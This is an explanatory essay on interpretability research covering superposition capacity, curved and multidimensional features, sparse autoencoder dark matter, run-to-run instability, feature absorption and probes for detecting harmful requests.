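The number of features still grows exponentially with the dimension, but the exponent is inversely proportional to the number of active features. Edmonds reaches the same kind of result in his notes, with the required dimension proportional to k ln N. A further calculation, about pairing features in opposite directions, gave the wrong answer when he applied it to a toy-model experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, and he wrote that there must be something wrong with his analysis.

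### Inputs that make interference add up

The noise formula assumes that the false signals partly cancel. For an unlucky combination of features, the false signals may all have the same sign, and then the error grows in proportion to k instead of √k. Edmonds mentions this worst case, and a paper from Cornell University works it out in full.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same idea. Features are linearly accessible if one can recover each feature's strength, to within a small error, by taking the dot product with some fixed vector. Elhage and colleagues had written that linear representations make features linearly accessible. Garg and colleagues prove that the two properties require different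 numbers of dimensions.

Their results cover every input with at most k active features out of N, however unlucky the combination. The table leaves out constant factors.

| How the features are read | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| By any calculation | k log(N/k) is enough |
| By dot products | k² log N is enough; at least k² log(N/k) / log k is necessary |

The row for any calculation comes from compressed sensing. Of all the lists of strengths that could have produced the activation vector, a method called basis pursuit finds the one with the smallest total. With suitable directions, this recovers the features exactly. But it involves a search, whereas a neuron computes only one dot product before its nonlinear function. If twice as many features are active, basis pursuit needs about twice as many dimensions and dot products need about four times as many.

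It is fairly easy to see why k² log N dimensions are enough for dot products. If no two directions overlap by more than a/k, then k active features can't shift a readout by more than a, even if all their false signals have the same sign. Putting e = a/k into the formula for random directions gives

d = 4k² ln N / a²

For a million features and an allowed error of one half, GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions are enough for 7 active features, even when interference is as bad as possible. The noise formula, which treats interference as random, gave about 100 for the same space. Real text probably lies somewhere between these cases. It isn't written to maximize interference, but related features tend to occur together, and their false signals may not cancel as random ones would.

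To prove that dot products need about k² dimensions, Garg and colleagues make a table of how strongly each feature's readout responds to every other feature. A table that comes from d dimensions has rank at most d, meaning that d of its rows are enough to build all the others. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that if a table has ones on its diagonal and a low rank, some of its other entries must be large. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large group of features and find an interfering pair in each. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then shows that some feature must have at least 2k others that interfere with it. At least k of those push its readout in the same direction, so if those k are active together, the readout fails.

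The lower bound still applies with a ReLU and an offset. It holds even when features are only on or off and the model only has to decide which are present.

### Directions that need not be perpendicular

In the cases so far, the model reads a feature along the same direction that represents it. Garg and colleagues also consider the case where these two directions differ, as they do in an SAE. This changes what the angles have to be.

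Two features from the start of this account, "French" at (1, 0) and "mentions a dog" at (0.6, 0.8), are 53 degrees apart, which is far from perpendicular, but the model can read each without interference from the other. If it reads "French" with the vector (1, −0.75), the French direction gives 1 and the dog direction gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. If it reads "dog" with (0, 1.25), the dog direction gives 1 and the French direction gives 0.

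Garg and colleagues show that this can work for a huge number of features. They start with nearly perpendicular directions, then add one large shared vector to all the directions that represent features and a different shared vector to all the directions used to read them. The representing directions now point almost the same way, and so do the reading directions, but every feature remains readable because its direction is nearly perpendicular to the vectors used to read the *other* features.

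The reading vectors in the French example have length 1.25, so they also magnify any other noise by a quarter. Garg and colleagues prove that if no vector may be much longer than 1 and the error has to be small, each feature's reading and representing directions nearly coincide, and different features are nearly perpendicular. Sanderson's arrangement is therefore one good way to store many features, and a natural one if vector lengths are limited, but the angles between feature directions aren't enough to tell how well a model can read the features.

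### Estimates for real models

The vectors in real models aren't always close to perpendicular. Luisto compared the vectors that models store for their tokens, before any context is added. In the smallest GPT-2, the average cosine between two token vectors is 0.27, an angle of about 74 degrees. In DistilBERT, a small model for analysing text, it is 0.53. Token vectors presumably combine several features, and the construction with a shared vector shows that such angles don't rule out good readouts.

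In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) used token vectors to estimate how many directions real models can fit. The estimate needs a value for e, which nobody sets by hand, so Guha used the average overlap between a model's token vectors plus two standard deviations, assuming that features overlap by about the same amount. Across dozens of open models, the values of e fell into two groups, above 0.2 and below 0.1, and Guha estimated capacities only for the models below 0.1.

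One of these is Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 dimensions and an e of 0.0645, or about 86.3 degrees. A formula for random directions, with its constant fitted to simulations, gives room for only 277, yet the model has 32,000 tokens. Guha inferred that training packs vectors far more tightly than chance does, and ran an optimiser to see how tight the packing can get. It raised each overlap to a power between 40 and 60 before adding them up, so it could not hide a few parallel pairs as Sanderson's program did. The results fitted the formula

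N = d · exp(d e²/1.293)

With a more flexible version of this formula, Guha calculated about 40 million directions for Llama 2 7B. The figures for most models in the low-overlap group were between 10⁵ and 10¹¹.

These figures are very uncertain. The fit used sets of 2,000 to 32,000 vectors, but the estimates extrapolate to millions and billions. cgadski made much the same objection to Yoder. The formula shown above also fits the data well, but for Llama 2 7B it gives 2.2 billion directions, more than 50 times as many as the flexible version. Choosing directions one at a time guarantees only about 27,000. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable, and that room for 40 million directions doesn't mean the model has learned 40 million features.

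A deeper problem with the comparison to random vectors is that the figure of 277 assumes no pair overlaps by more than 0.0645, while Guha's measure allows some pairs to exceed that value. The same measure gives 2/√4,096, or about 0.031, for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Llama's token vectors overlap about twice as much as random ones, so they are hardly evidence of unusually tight packing.

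Models may not need tight packing. With 10 trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions, the width of the largest Llama 2 model, a typical direction overlaps its closest neighbour by only about 0.08. With 100,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the overlap is about 0.16. A wide model could hold a hundred million times as many features as a narrow one with less overlap between neighbours. The number of features that can be active at once is probably the tighter limit.

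### Whether this explains why larger models do better

Sanderson's remark about scale is tentative, though the written lesson drops the word "partially".

His arithmetic is right for a fixed angle. At 85 degrees, ten times GPT-3's dimensions would raise the estimate for random directions from 14 billion to about 10¹⁰¹. But this makes it harder to explain why larger models are better, because if GPT-3 already has room for 14 billion directions, or 10²¹, it is hard to see what a model would do with more. The blogger who miscalculated GPT-2's capacity as 662,000 ideas noticed this problem and reasonably asked why anyone needed to build models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

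With sparsity included, adding dimensions brings useful but not exponential gains. Under the formula d = 8k ln N, a model with ten times as many dimensions can have about ten times as many features active at once, if the total number of features is fixed. If the number of active features stays the same, the average squared noise, k/d, falls to a tenth. This is close to what Bricken told Patel, that a bigger model can keep its representations cleaner.

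Besides directions, a model needs neurons to compute features and parameters to hold facts. Adler and Shavit showed that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. A larger model usually has more of all these, as well as more layers and training data, so width alone can't explain its better performance.

Guha's survey is the most direct evidence on how real models use the extra room, and it gives the idea little support. Within the low-overlap group, wider models tended to have smaller overlaps, which gives up some of the capacity that the extra dimensions provide. Guha suggests that reliable readouts may matter more than raw capacity in larger models, but notes that few of the models had more than 6,000 dimensions. Random vectors also overlap less in wider spaces, so the trend may have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve anything the models learned. Guha proposes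 checking whether capacity predicts benchmark scores, but leaves that test to future work.

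## Features as directions in two explainers of late 2024

The calculations of how many features fit in a space mostly assume that each feature has one direction, and that its strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. In a November 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Chris Olah explained why he expects networks to work roughly this way. The interview is the last part of a five-hour episode about Anthropic, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* contains the full text.

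### From a car detector to superposition

Olah began with InceptionV1, where one neuron detects cars by combining detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. He said that the next layer may store a little of the car in several neurons that mainly detect dogs, so something like a car concept is still there but no single neuron represents it. Researchers use the word "features" for what they would have liked neurons to be, which Olah called "these idealized neurons". In 2023 he had admitted that he had no compelling definition of a feature. His later description is easier to picture, but it doesn't include a way to recognise one.

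Olah introduced the linear representation hypothesis, which he called the core hypothesis of this research. In a linear representation, the more a car detector fires, the more confident the model is that a car is present. In a nonlinear one, a value between one and two might mean one thing and a value between three and four something unrelated. He thought networks could use nonlinear representations, but that doing so would be inefficient.

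Olah's main illustration was word arithmetic. If "king" combines male and royal directions, as in Nanda's example, then king − man + woman gives queen. Similarly, sushi − Japan + Italy gives something close to pizza. Olah cared most that one can change the gender without changing the royalty, or change the country and still have food.

Superposition follows from a problem with treating features as directions. Word vectors may have 500 or 1,000 dimensions, and if all the directions were perpendicular, 500 dimensions could represent only 500 concepts. Concepts such as "plural", "verb" and "adjective" might leave no direction for Italy. Olah's solution was compressed sensing, which can work here because neither Japan nor Italy appears in most text.

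Olah made clear that superposition is a hypothesis and explained why anyone would propose it. He also avoided Bricken's slip about parameters by naming the number of parameters as one upper limit on how many concepts a network can hold. The interview is harder to follow in the transcript than in the audio, because the transcript repeatedly prints "superstition" instead of "superposition."

### "Still" a linear representation

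Olah said yes before Fridman had finished asking whether the linear hypothesis holds. He said everything he had seen in naturally trained networks was consistent with it, although he thought the question was still open for some very small models. He mentioned recent work on multidimensional features, where a feature has "a manifold of directions" (a continuous curve or surface of them) instead of one. "This, to me, still seems like a linear representation," he said. Fridman didn't ask him why.

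Olah had given his reasons in writing that July, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He acknowledged that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He now cared mainly about the second, which requires two properties:

- Composition as addition: the model represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
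- Intensity as scaling: making a feature stronger or weaker stretches or shrinks its vector without changing what it means.

A curve of directions can have both properties. Each point on the curve has its own ray from zero. Moving along that ray changes the intensity but not the meaning, which changes only when the vector changes direction.

Olah also defended using the linear picture even if it turns out to be wrong. A colleague had pointed out to him that people built early engines while believing heat was a fluid called caloric, so a false hypothesis can support useful work. This is a good reason to keep using the linear picture in research, but not evidence that it is true.

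### Days of the week in a circle

The work that prompted Olah's clarification came from a group at MIT. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a feature with several dimensions is more than a bundle of simpler ones. Their definition allows any rotation and shift of the feature's coordinates, followed by a split into two groups, a and b. The feature is reducible if some such split passes either of two tests:

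- a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of two that never occur together, one of which has fewer dimensions. Breeds of dog would be an example if each breed had its own direction.

If no split passes, the feature is irreducible. A feature whose points are spread evenly around a circle is irreducible because the two coordinates depend on each other. When the horizontal coordinate is at its maximum, the vertical coordinate must be zero. Rotating the axes doesn't remove this dependence, since a circle looks the same from every angle. Also, no straight line contains more than a tiny share of the points.

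Real data rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers measured how close each candidate came. To find candidates, they grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by similarity and looked at what each group reconstructed together. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

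Such a circle is hard to see in an SAE's features. The SAE could represent every point on the circle with a few directions, but it would often need two active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It tends instead to learn many similar directions, each for a small part of the circle. A researcher who looked at them one at a time might see an ordinary Monday feature and an ordinary Tuesday feature, and miss that they form a circle.

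The arrangement matters when a model calculates with days. The table compares three ways to store them.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Moving one day forward | Irreducible and multidimensional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven points on a line | 1 | Add a fixed amount, but jump back after Sunday | No, one-dimensional |
| A separate direction for each day | 7 | Replace one direction with the next | No, a mixture |
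| Seven points on a circle | 2 | Turn by about 51 degrees | Yes, approximately |

The word arithmetic in the king-and-queen example fails on the circle of days. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday, so adding the first step seven times leads far from the circle instead of back to Monday. Rotating the vector works, and a model can do that by multiplying it by a matrix.

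### Testing whether the model uses the circle

A model might not use a pattern in its activation vectors to produce its answers, so Engels and colleagues gave models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, so having the circles isn't enough to do the calculation.

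For the two larger models, the researchers then changed the starting day inside the network. They fitted a linear probe that maps each day to its place on a circle:

circle(α) = (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Here α is the number of the day. The researchers moved the activation vector to another day's position in this plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model towards the answer for the new day almost as much as swapping in the whole activation vector from a prompt about that day. The two dimensions of the circle therefore contain nearly everything the model needs about the starting day.

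They also tried points inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. In another test, Mistral placed "very late on Monday" further towards Tuesday, and "very early on Monday" further towards Sunday. Olah had suggested that placing "midnight on Tuesday" between two days would be a sign of a truly continuous feature, so this result is evidence for one.

Engels and colleagues had ranked 1,000 groups of SAE directions in GPT-2 by how irreducible they seemed, and the groups for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. But they found few other interpretable multidimensional features, and didn't know whether few exist or their method missed them. The circles refute the claim that every feature has a single direction, but it could still be true of most features.

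### Counting characters on a curve

Some of the best evidence for curved features comes from a paper that Olah co-wrote and his company, Anthropic, published. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters are already on the line, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

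The model stores the character count along a twisting curve, rather than along a single direction with a longer vector for a higher count. When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed this curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicted the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variance. That accuracy doesn't show that the count lies on a straight line, because a probe can also succeed on a curve like this one, just as height tells you how far up a spiral staircase someone is.

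To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers took a prompt with 42 characters on its last line. They subtracted the average vector for 42 from the activation vector, added the average for another count, and left the rest unchanged. Making this swap within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why one dimension would not be enough, the first of which is resolution. If each character added the same amount along one direction, a count of 150 would need a vector 150 times as long as a count of 1. Transformers also rescale their vectors before using them, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the rest of the vector has length 10 and each character adds 1 at right angles to it. The first character turns the vector by 5.7 degrees, but the 150th turns it by only 0.025 degrees, so the high counts are nearly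 indistinguishable after rescaling. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors longer.

The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. If both are lengths along a single direction, their dot product is just a multiple of count times width, which keeps rising as the count rises and has no peak near the end of the line. If they are angles, an attention head can turn one by a fixed offset before taking the dot product. On a simple circle, the result would be

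cos(θ_count + offset − θ_width)

This is largest when the count is slightly below the width, which is when the model needs to detect that the line is about to end. The researchers found attention heads that do this with the real curves. Several heads use different offsets, because a single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

The geometry becomes simpler at the last step. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where both curves are only slightly bent, so a flat boundary separates "fits" from "doesn't fit" well. One model can therefore use a strongly curved representation in its early layers and something close to the textbook picture near the end.

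T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, also found SAE features that respond most at one position on the line and less on either side. Automatically generated labels for these features often missed their role in counting, which suggests that a list of labelled directions can leave out what the directions do together.

### What "linear" still rules out

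Olah's reply to Fridman applies to both cases. In Mistral, moving a point away from the centre of the circle left the answer much the same, as it should if scaling a feature changes only its intensity. In Claude, the researchers could swap one count for another by subtraction and addition, as expected if features combine by addition. The MIT group now agrees with Olah about the word "linear". They first released their paper as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, then added "One-Dimensionally" to the title of the published version. In a footnote, they explain that their features are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace with few dimensions.

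Olah's definition would rule out some networks. In small recurrent networks, Csordás and others found what they called onion representations, where a vector's size, rather than its direction, encodes an item's position in a sequence, so making the vector longer changes its meaning. Olah wrote that it would be "back to the drawing board" if large language models worked like this.

But the definition would still hold if the seven days were scattered at random over a sphere, since each would have its own ray that keeps its meaning as it stretches. So "linear" in this sense doesn't predict a circle, a helix or any other arrangement, even though the arrangement lets the models calculate. The definition also gives little support to the idea, which many listeners probably took from the interview, that a model has a long list of concepts with one direction for each. Olah wrote that a curved feature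 is something like an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged.

This makes superposition harder to define, because it depends on how one counts features. If each of the 150 character counts is a feature, Claude represents 25 features per dimension across six dimensions. If the count is one feature, it takes up six dimensions, which is the opposite of superposition. Engels and colleagues propose counting irreducible features, each with a small subspace that is nearly perpendicular to the others. That gives a clear answer for the character count, but it requires a reliable way to find the irreducible features, and their measures only show how reducible a feature is.

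The speaker in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, set out to learn whether the hypothesis was true but soon turned to what it means. He found at least three distinct meanings in the literature. Olah's "yes" is well supported for the meaning Olah had adopted by then, but wrong for the older one, in which every feature has a single direction. Olah's word arithmetic is likely to leave a newcomer with that older meaning.

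### Welch Labs and the unseen features

Olah also told Fridman that much of what is inside a network may stay invisible to sparse autoencoders. He compared the autoencoders to a telescope that shows more and fainter stars as it improves, and likened what they may never show to dark matter. He worried about what that would mean for safety.

A month later, the educational video channel Welch Labs used this comparison as the title of a video. Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024) follows the residual stream through the 26 layers of Gemma, a language model from Google. It turns to neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated concepts at 6:10, superposition at 6:28 and sparse autoencoders at 6:56. It spends less than half a minute on superposition, compared with several minutes in Olah's interview.

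The video contrasts these mixed neurons with those in vision models, which cleanly detect faces or cars. It uses superposition to explain why language models have more mixed neurons. Olah has made that comparison too, but it overstates the difference. Many neurons in the vision model InceptionV1 also respond to unrelated things, as Olah told Fridman.

The extracted features come from Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma models. At 9:05 the video covers steering, in which researchers clamp a feature at a chosen value and see how the model's output changes. This is a good way to show that a direction affects behaviour, but it can't show that the feature is one-dimensional, because clamping would also work on a single point of a curve. Olah makes the same point about probes and steering in general in his written update.

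Welch Labs, like Olah, uses "dark matter" to mean the features that researchers know must exist in a model but haven't extracted. Olah's example in the July update was San Francisco. An SAE with 13 million features had some for the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such things, which suggests over a billion features in total, most of them extremely rare.

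### Measuring what the autoencoder leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the term a meaning they could measure. Their dark matter is the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to rebuild:

error = x − x̂

where x is the original vector and x̂ is the reconstruction. In Claude 3 Sonnet, by Templeton and colleagues' figures, this part held up to 35% of the variance. Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied two sizes of Gemma 2, using Gemma Scope, and also Llama 3.1 8B. They asked how much of the error a linear function of x can predict.

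In the French music example, suppose an SAE has a direction for "French" but none for "about music". It rebuilds the vector (0.9, 0.4) as (0.9, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0.4). A linear function that keeps only the second entry of x predicts this error exactly. Now suppose the SAE has the music direction but treats strengths below 0.5 as zero. The error is 0.4 for a text with strength 0.4 and zero for one with strength 0.8, and no linear function of the strength gives both values. Error that a linear function can predict therefore suggests missing directions, and the remaining error suggests some other failure.

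The researchers fitted their predictions on 150,000 activation vectors and tested them on another 97,000. A linear function predicted about half of the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. It predicted the size of the error much better, usually accounting for 70% to 95% of the variance. Larger SAEs tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers, the part that a linear function can't predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, as long as the average number of active directions didn't change. Only the predictable part shrank. If this continues, larger SAEs will stop improving before they explain everything. In some other layers, the unpredictable part fell a little.

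The two parts also differed modestly when the researchers trained new SAEs on them. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't just harmless noise.

A plain-language summary from IAIFI, the physics and AI institute that Tegmark belongs to, describes "a fundamental ceiling" on what SAEs can explain, but the paper only extrapolates a flat trend to untested sizes. The summary also contradicts the paper by claiming that only the unpredictable part does harm in proportion to its size.

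The unpredictable part of the error also doesn't consist simply of curved features. If an SAE misses the circle of days entirely, the error is the vector's projection onto the plane of the circle, which is a linear function of x and therefore predictable. If the SAE approximates the circle with a few directions, small errors remain between them, and these are harder to predict. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they rebuilt the character-count curve from ten features, which left slight kinks near each one.

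Olah's rare features may hardly show up in this measurement. If a billion missing features were each active on one token in a billion, each token would activate one of them on average, alongside the nearly 300 directions that the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet used per token. An SAE could rebuild almost all of the activation vector and still have no direction for most of the model's features.

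## Doubts about extracted features in interviews since 2025

The 3Blue1Brown lesson presents sparse autoencoders as an attempt to extract "what the true features are". This suggests that a model has one correct list of features, which a good enough tool would find. Bricken had given Patel reason to doubt this in March 2024, when he said that a sparse autoencoder finds as many features as it has capacity for.

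Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a true list of features would have to be unique and complete, with no entry that breaks down into smaller ones. Several groups have tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce such a list. In July 2025 Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, explained the weaknesses of SAEs to a general audience on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

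### Training the same autoencoder twice

An SAE begins training with random numbers, which depend on a starting value called a seed. If there is one true list of features and SAEs find it, SAEs trained with different seeds should find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on a small language model, Pythia 160M. Both received the same data in the same order, and only the seed differed.

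An SAE's directions come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each direction in one SAE with one in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They ran it once on the vectors used for reading and once on those used for writing, and counted a direction as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 (an angle of up to about 46 degrees) in each case. Only 42% of the 32,768 directions were shared. They then trained seven more SAEs and found that about 35% of the directions in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

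This is still far more agreement than chance would produce. Pythia 160M has 768 dimensions, and 100,000 random directions in that space typically overlap their closest neighbours by only about 0.16. But many of the directions that weren't shared also made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted fairly well where it would be active. The direction paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. One training run can therefore miss an interpretable direction that another finds.

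Two later studies found more agreement. All three studies used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest directions for each token and set the rest to zero.

| | Model | Directions per SAE | Runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 9 | 42% shared between the first two runs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 2 | 30% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | 3 | Average cosine of 0.80 between partners |
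| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 96 | A direction recurs in about 75% of other runs |

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argued that researchers had been too pessimistic. Their figure of 0.80 is an average similarity, so it isn't directly comparable to a share of directions above a threshold. They also used smaller SAEs, which tend to agree more, and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. Paulo and Belrose found that older SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more across training runs than TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found the opposite.

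Their simulations are more useful for deciding whether a true list of features exists. They trained SAEs with 160 directions on artificial data made from 80 known features. The best match for each true feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but two SAEs matched each other at only 0.77. An SAE with spare directions can represent the same feature in several almost equally good ways, and different runs learn different ones. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that there is no true list.

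SAEs for language models may have too few directions, which is the opposite problem. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 80 directions for 800 features, the two figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. In Pythia, the most frequently active directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with their partners, while the rarest averaged 0.51. The lower similarity for rare directions is a problem for Olah's 2023 hope of finding every relevant feature, however rare.

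### Different directions for the same region

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to see which directions recur across runs. Most recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

The unstable directions had less effect on the model's predictions. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones to allow for how rarely they were active. The unstable directions also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable directions.

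The unstable directions rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same part of the space in each run. This can happen, for example, when data are spread evenly around a circle. One SAE can rebuild every point from three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another can do so equally well from directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction in the first SAE is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the second, which gives a cosine of 0.5, too low to count as a match by the usual threshold. Yet both SAEs represent the same circle, and no set of three directions is the correct one.

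*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a similar effect for curved features in general, which SAEs can split into parts that each cover a small stretch of the curve. It is less clear how much of the instability in GPT-2 this effect explains. The region Gerasimov and colleagues found is large, with an effective dimension of more than 450, or about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

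A direction that recurs isn't necessarily a true feature. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Gerasimov et al., 2026), a survey, points out that recurrence doesn't confirm what a direction means. It also cites work by Heap and others, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. These models had learned nothing, but automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of the SAEs' directions.

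### What larger autoencoders add and combine

Leask and colleagues tested whether a small SAE is just a coarser version of a large one, with a single direction for birds where the large one has one for each of several species. They added directions from larger SAEs to smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If an added direction reduces the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, it carries information that was missing. If the error goes up, the direction duplicates information the smaller SAE already had.

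They did this with eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 directions, and with two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The larger SAEs contained both finer versions of existing directions and new ones. For example, the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 directions had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE half its size had nothing similar. Of the 1,536 directions, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller SAE. So the smaller SAE's set of directions was incomplete, and in the range that they stitched, each SAE improved on the next smaller one.

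A larger SAE might be more complete, but its directions are often combinations of simpler ones. To show this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of another. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 directions of its own and used about four of them to rebuild each original. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E.

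The researchers then gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked which of five original directions they came from. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the directions of a small SAE trained in the ordinary way on GPT-2, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined directions that the smaller one kept separate. The sparsity penalty encourages this for the same reason that it favours a single entry for "king" over separate entries for "male" and "royal".

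I find the evidence that Einstein's direction can be divided more convincing than the evidence that its parts are fundamental.

The meta-SAE left about 45% of the variance in the original directions unexplained, and some of its parts look odd. For example, it rebuilt the direction for the Android operating system partly from one for Californian cities. The number of parts, like the size of the original SAE, was the researchers' choice. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether true units exist and don't claim to have found them.

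### A direction that skips "short"

Larger SAEs can also create gaps in general features that smaller ones represent well. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with first letters because a word's first letter is easy to check. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found a direction that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word.

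Sparsity explains the gap. Suppose the feature "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the feature for the word "short" has (0, 1). If we ignore everything else about the tokens, "sand" has the vector (1, 0) and "short" has (1, 1), because it also starts with S. An SAE could learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or it could learn (1, 0) and (1, 1).

| Token | Active if learned separately | Penalty | Active after absorption | Penalty |
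|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | "starts with S" | λ | "starts with S" | λ |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | 2λ | "short" only | 1.41λ |

Both versions rebuild the vectors perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. Its direction for "short" already includes the first letter, so the general direction must stay inactive or the letter would count twice. The SAE can keep it inactive by computing its activation with the vector (1, −1), which gives 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

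To check that this happens in the real model, they removed the contribution of the SAE's "short" direction, which made the model much worse at naming the first letter. They then repeated the test after taking out the part of that direction that pointed towards "starts with S", and the effect disappeared. This showed that the "short" direction had taken over the information about the word's first letter.

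Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. It is also easy to miss, because a researcher who looks at the texts where the direction is most active will see only words that start with S and will have no reason to search for the missing ones. A direction for deception could have similar gaps.

The paper also includes a toy experiment with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. The SAE got the features wrong even though the data had a true list of them and no superposition. Like the simulations by Song and colleagues, the experiment shows that an SAE's failure can come from the SAE itself rather than from the absence of true features.

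### Probes and harmful requests

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether SAE directions were good enough for practical use. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test on Gemma 2 9B in which they tried to detect harmful user requests. Many of the requests included jailbreaks, instructions meant to stop a model from refusing. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text.

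They compared SAEs with an ordinary linear probe that could use the whole activation vector. The probes were trained on about 4,000 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. If an SAE had found the features that the model uses, a few of its directions should have been enough to classify the examples well, including those with new jailbreaks.

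The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompts. No single SAE direction could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 directions did well on familiar kinds of prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell why. The model might have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the probe was adding up many smaller ones and the SAE was working as intended. Or the feature might exist and the SAE might have failed to learn it. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original vectors, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model has a single feature for harmful intent, since a probe finds whatever direction separates the examples. Smith and colleagues wrote that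 it was unclear to them whether "true concepts" exist.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison. SAEs at first looked promising for tasks such as spotting poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results. In a post about the paper, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

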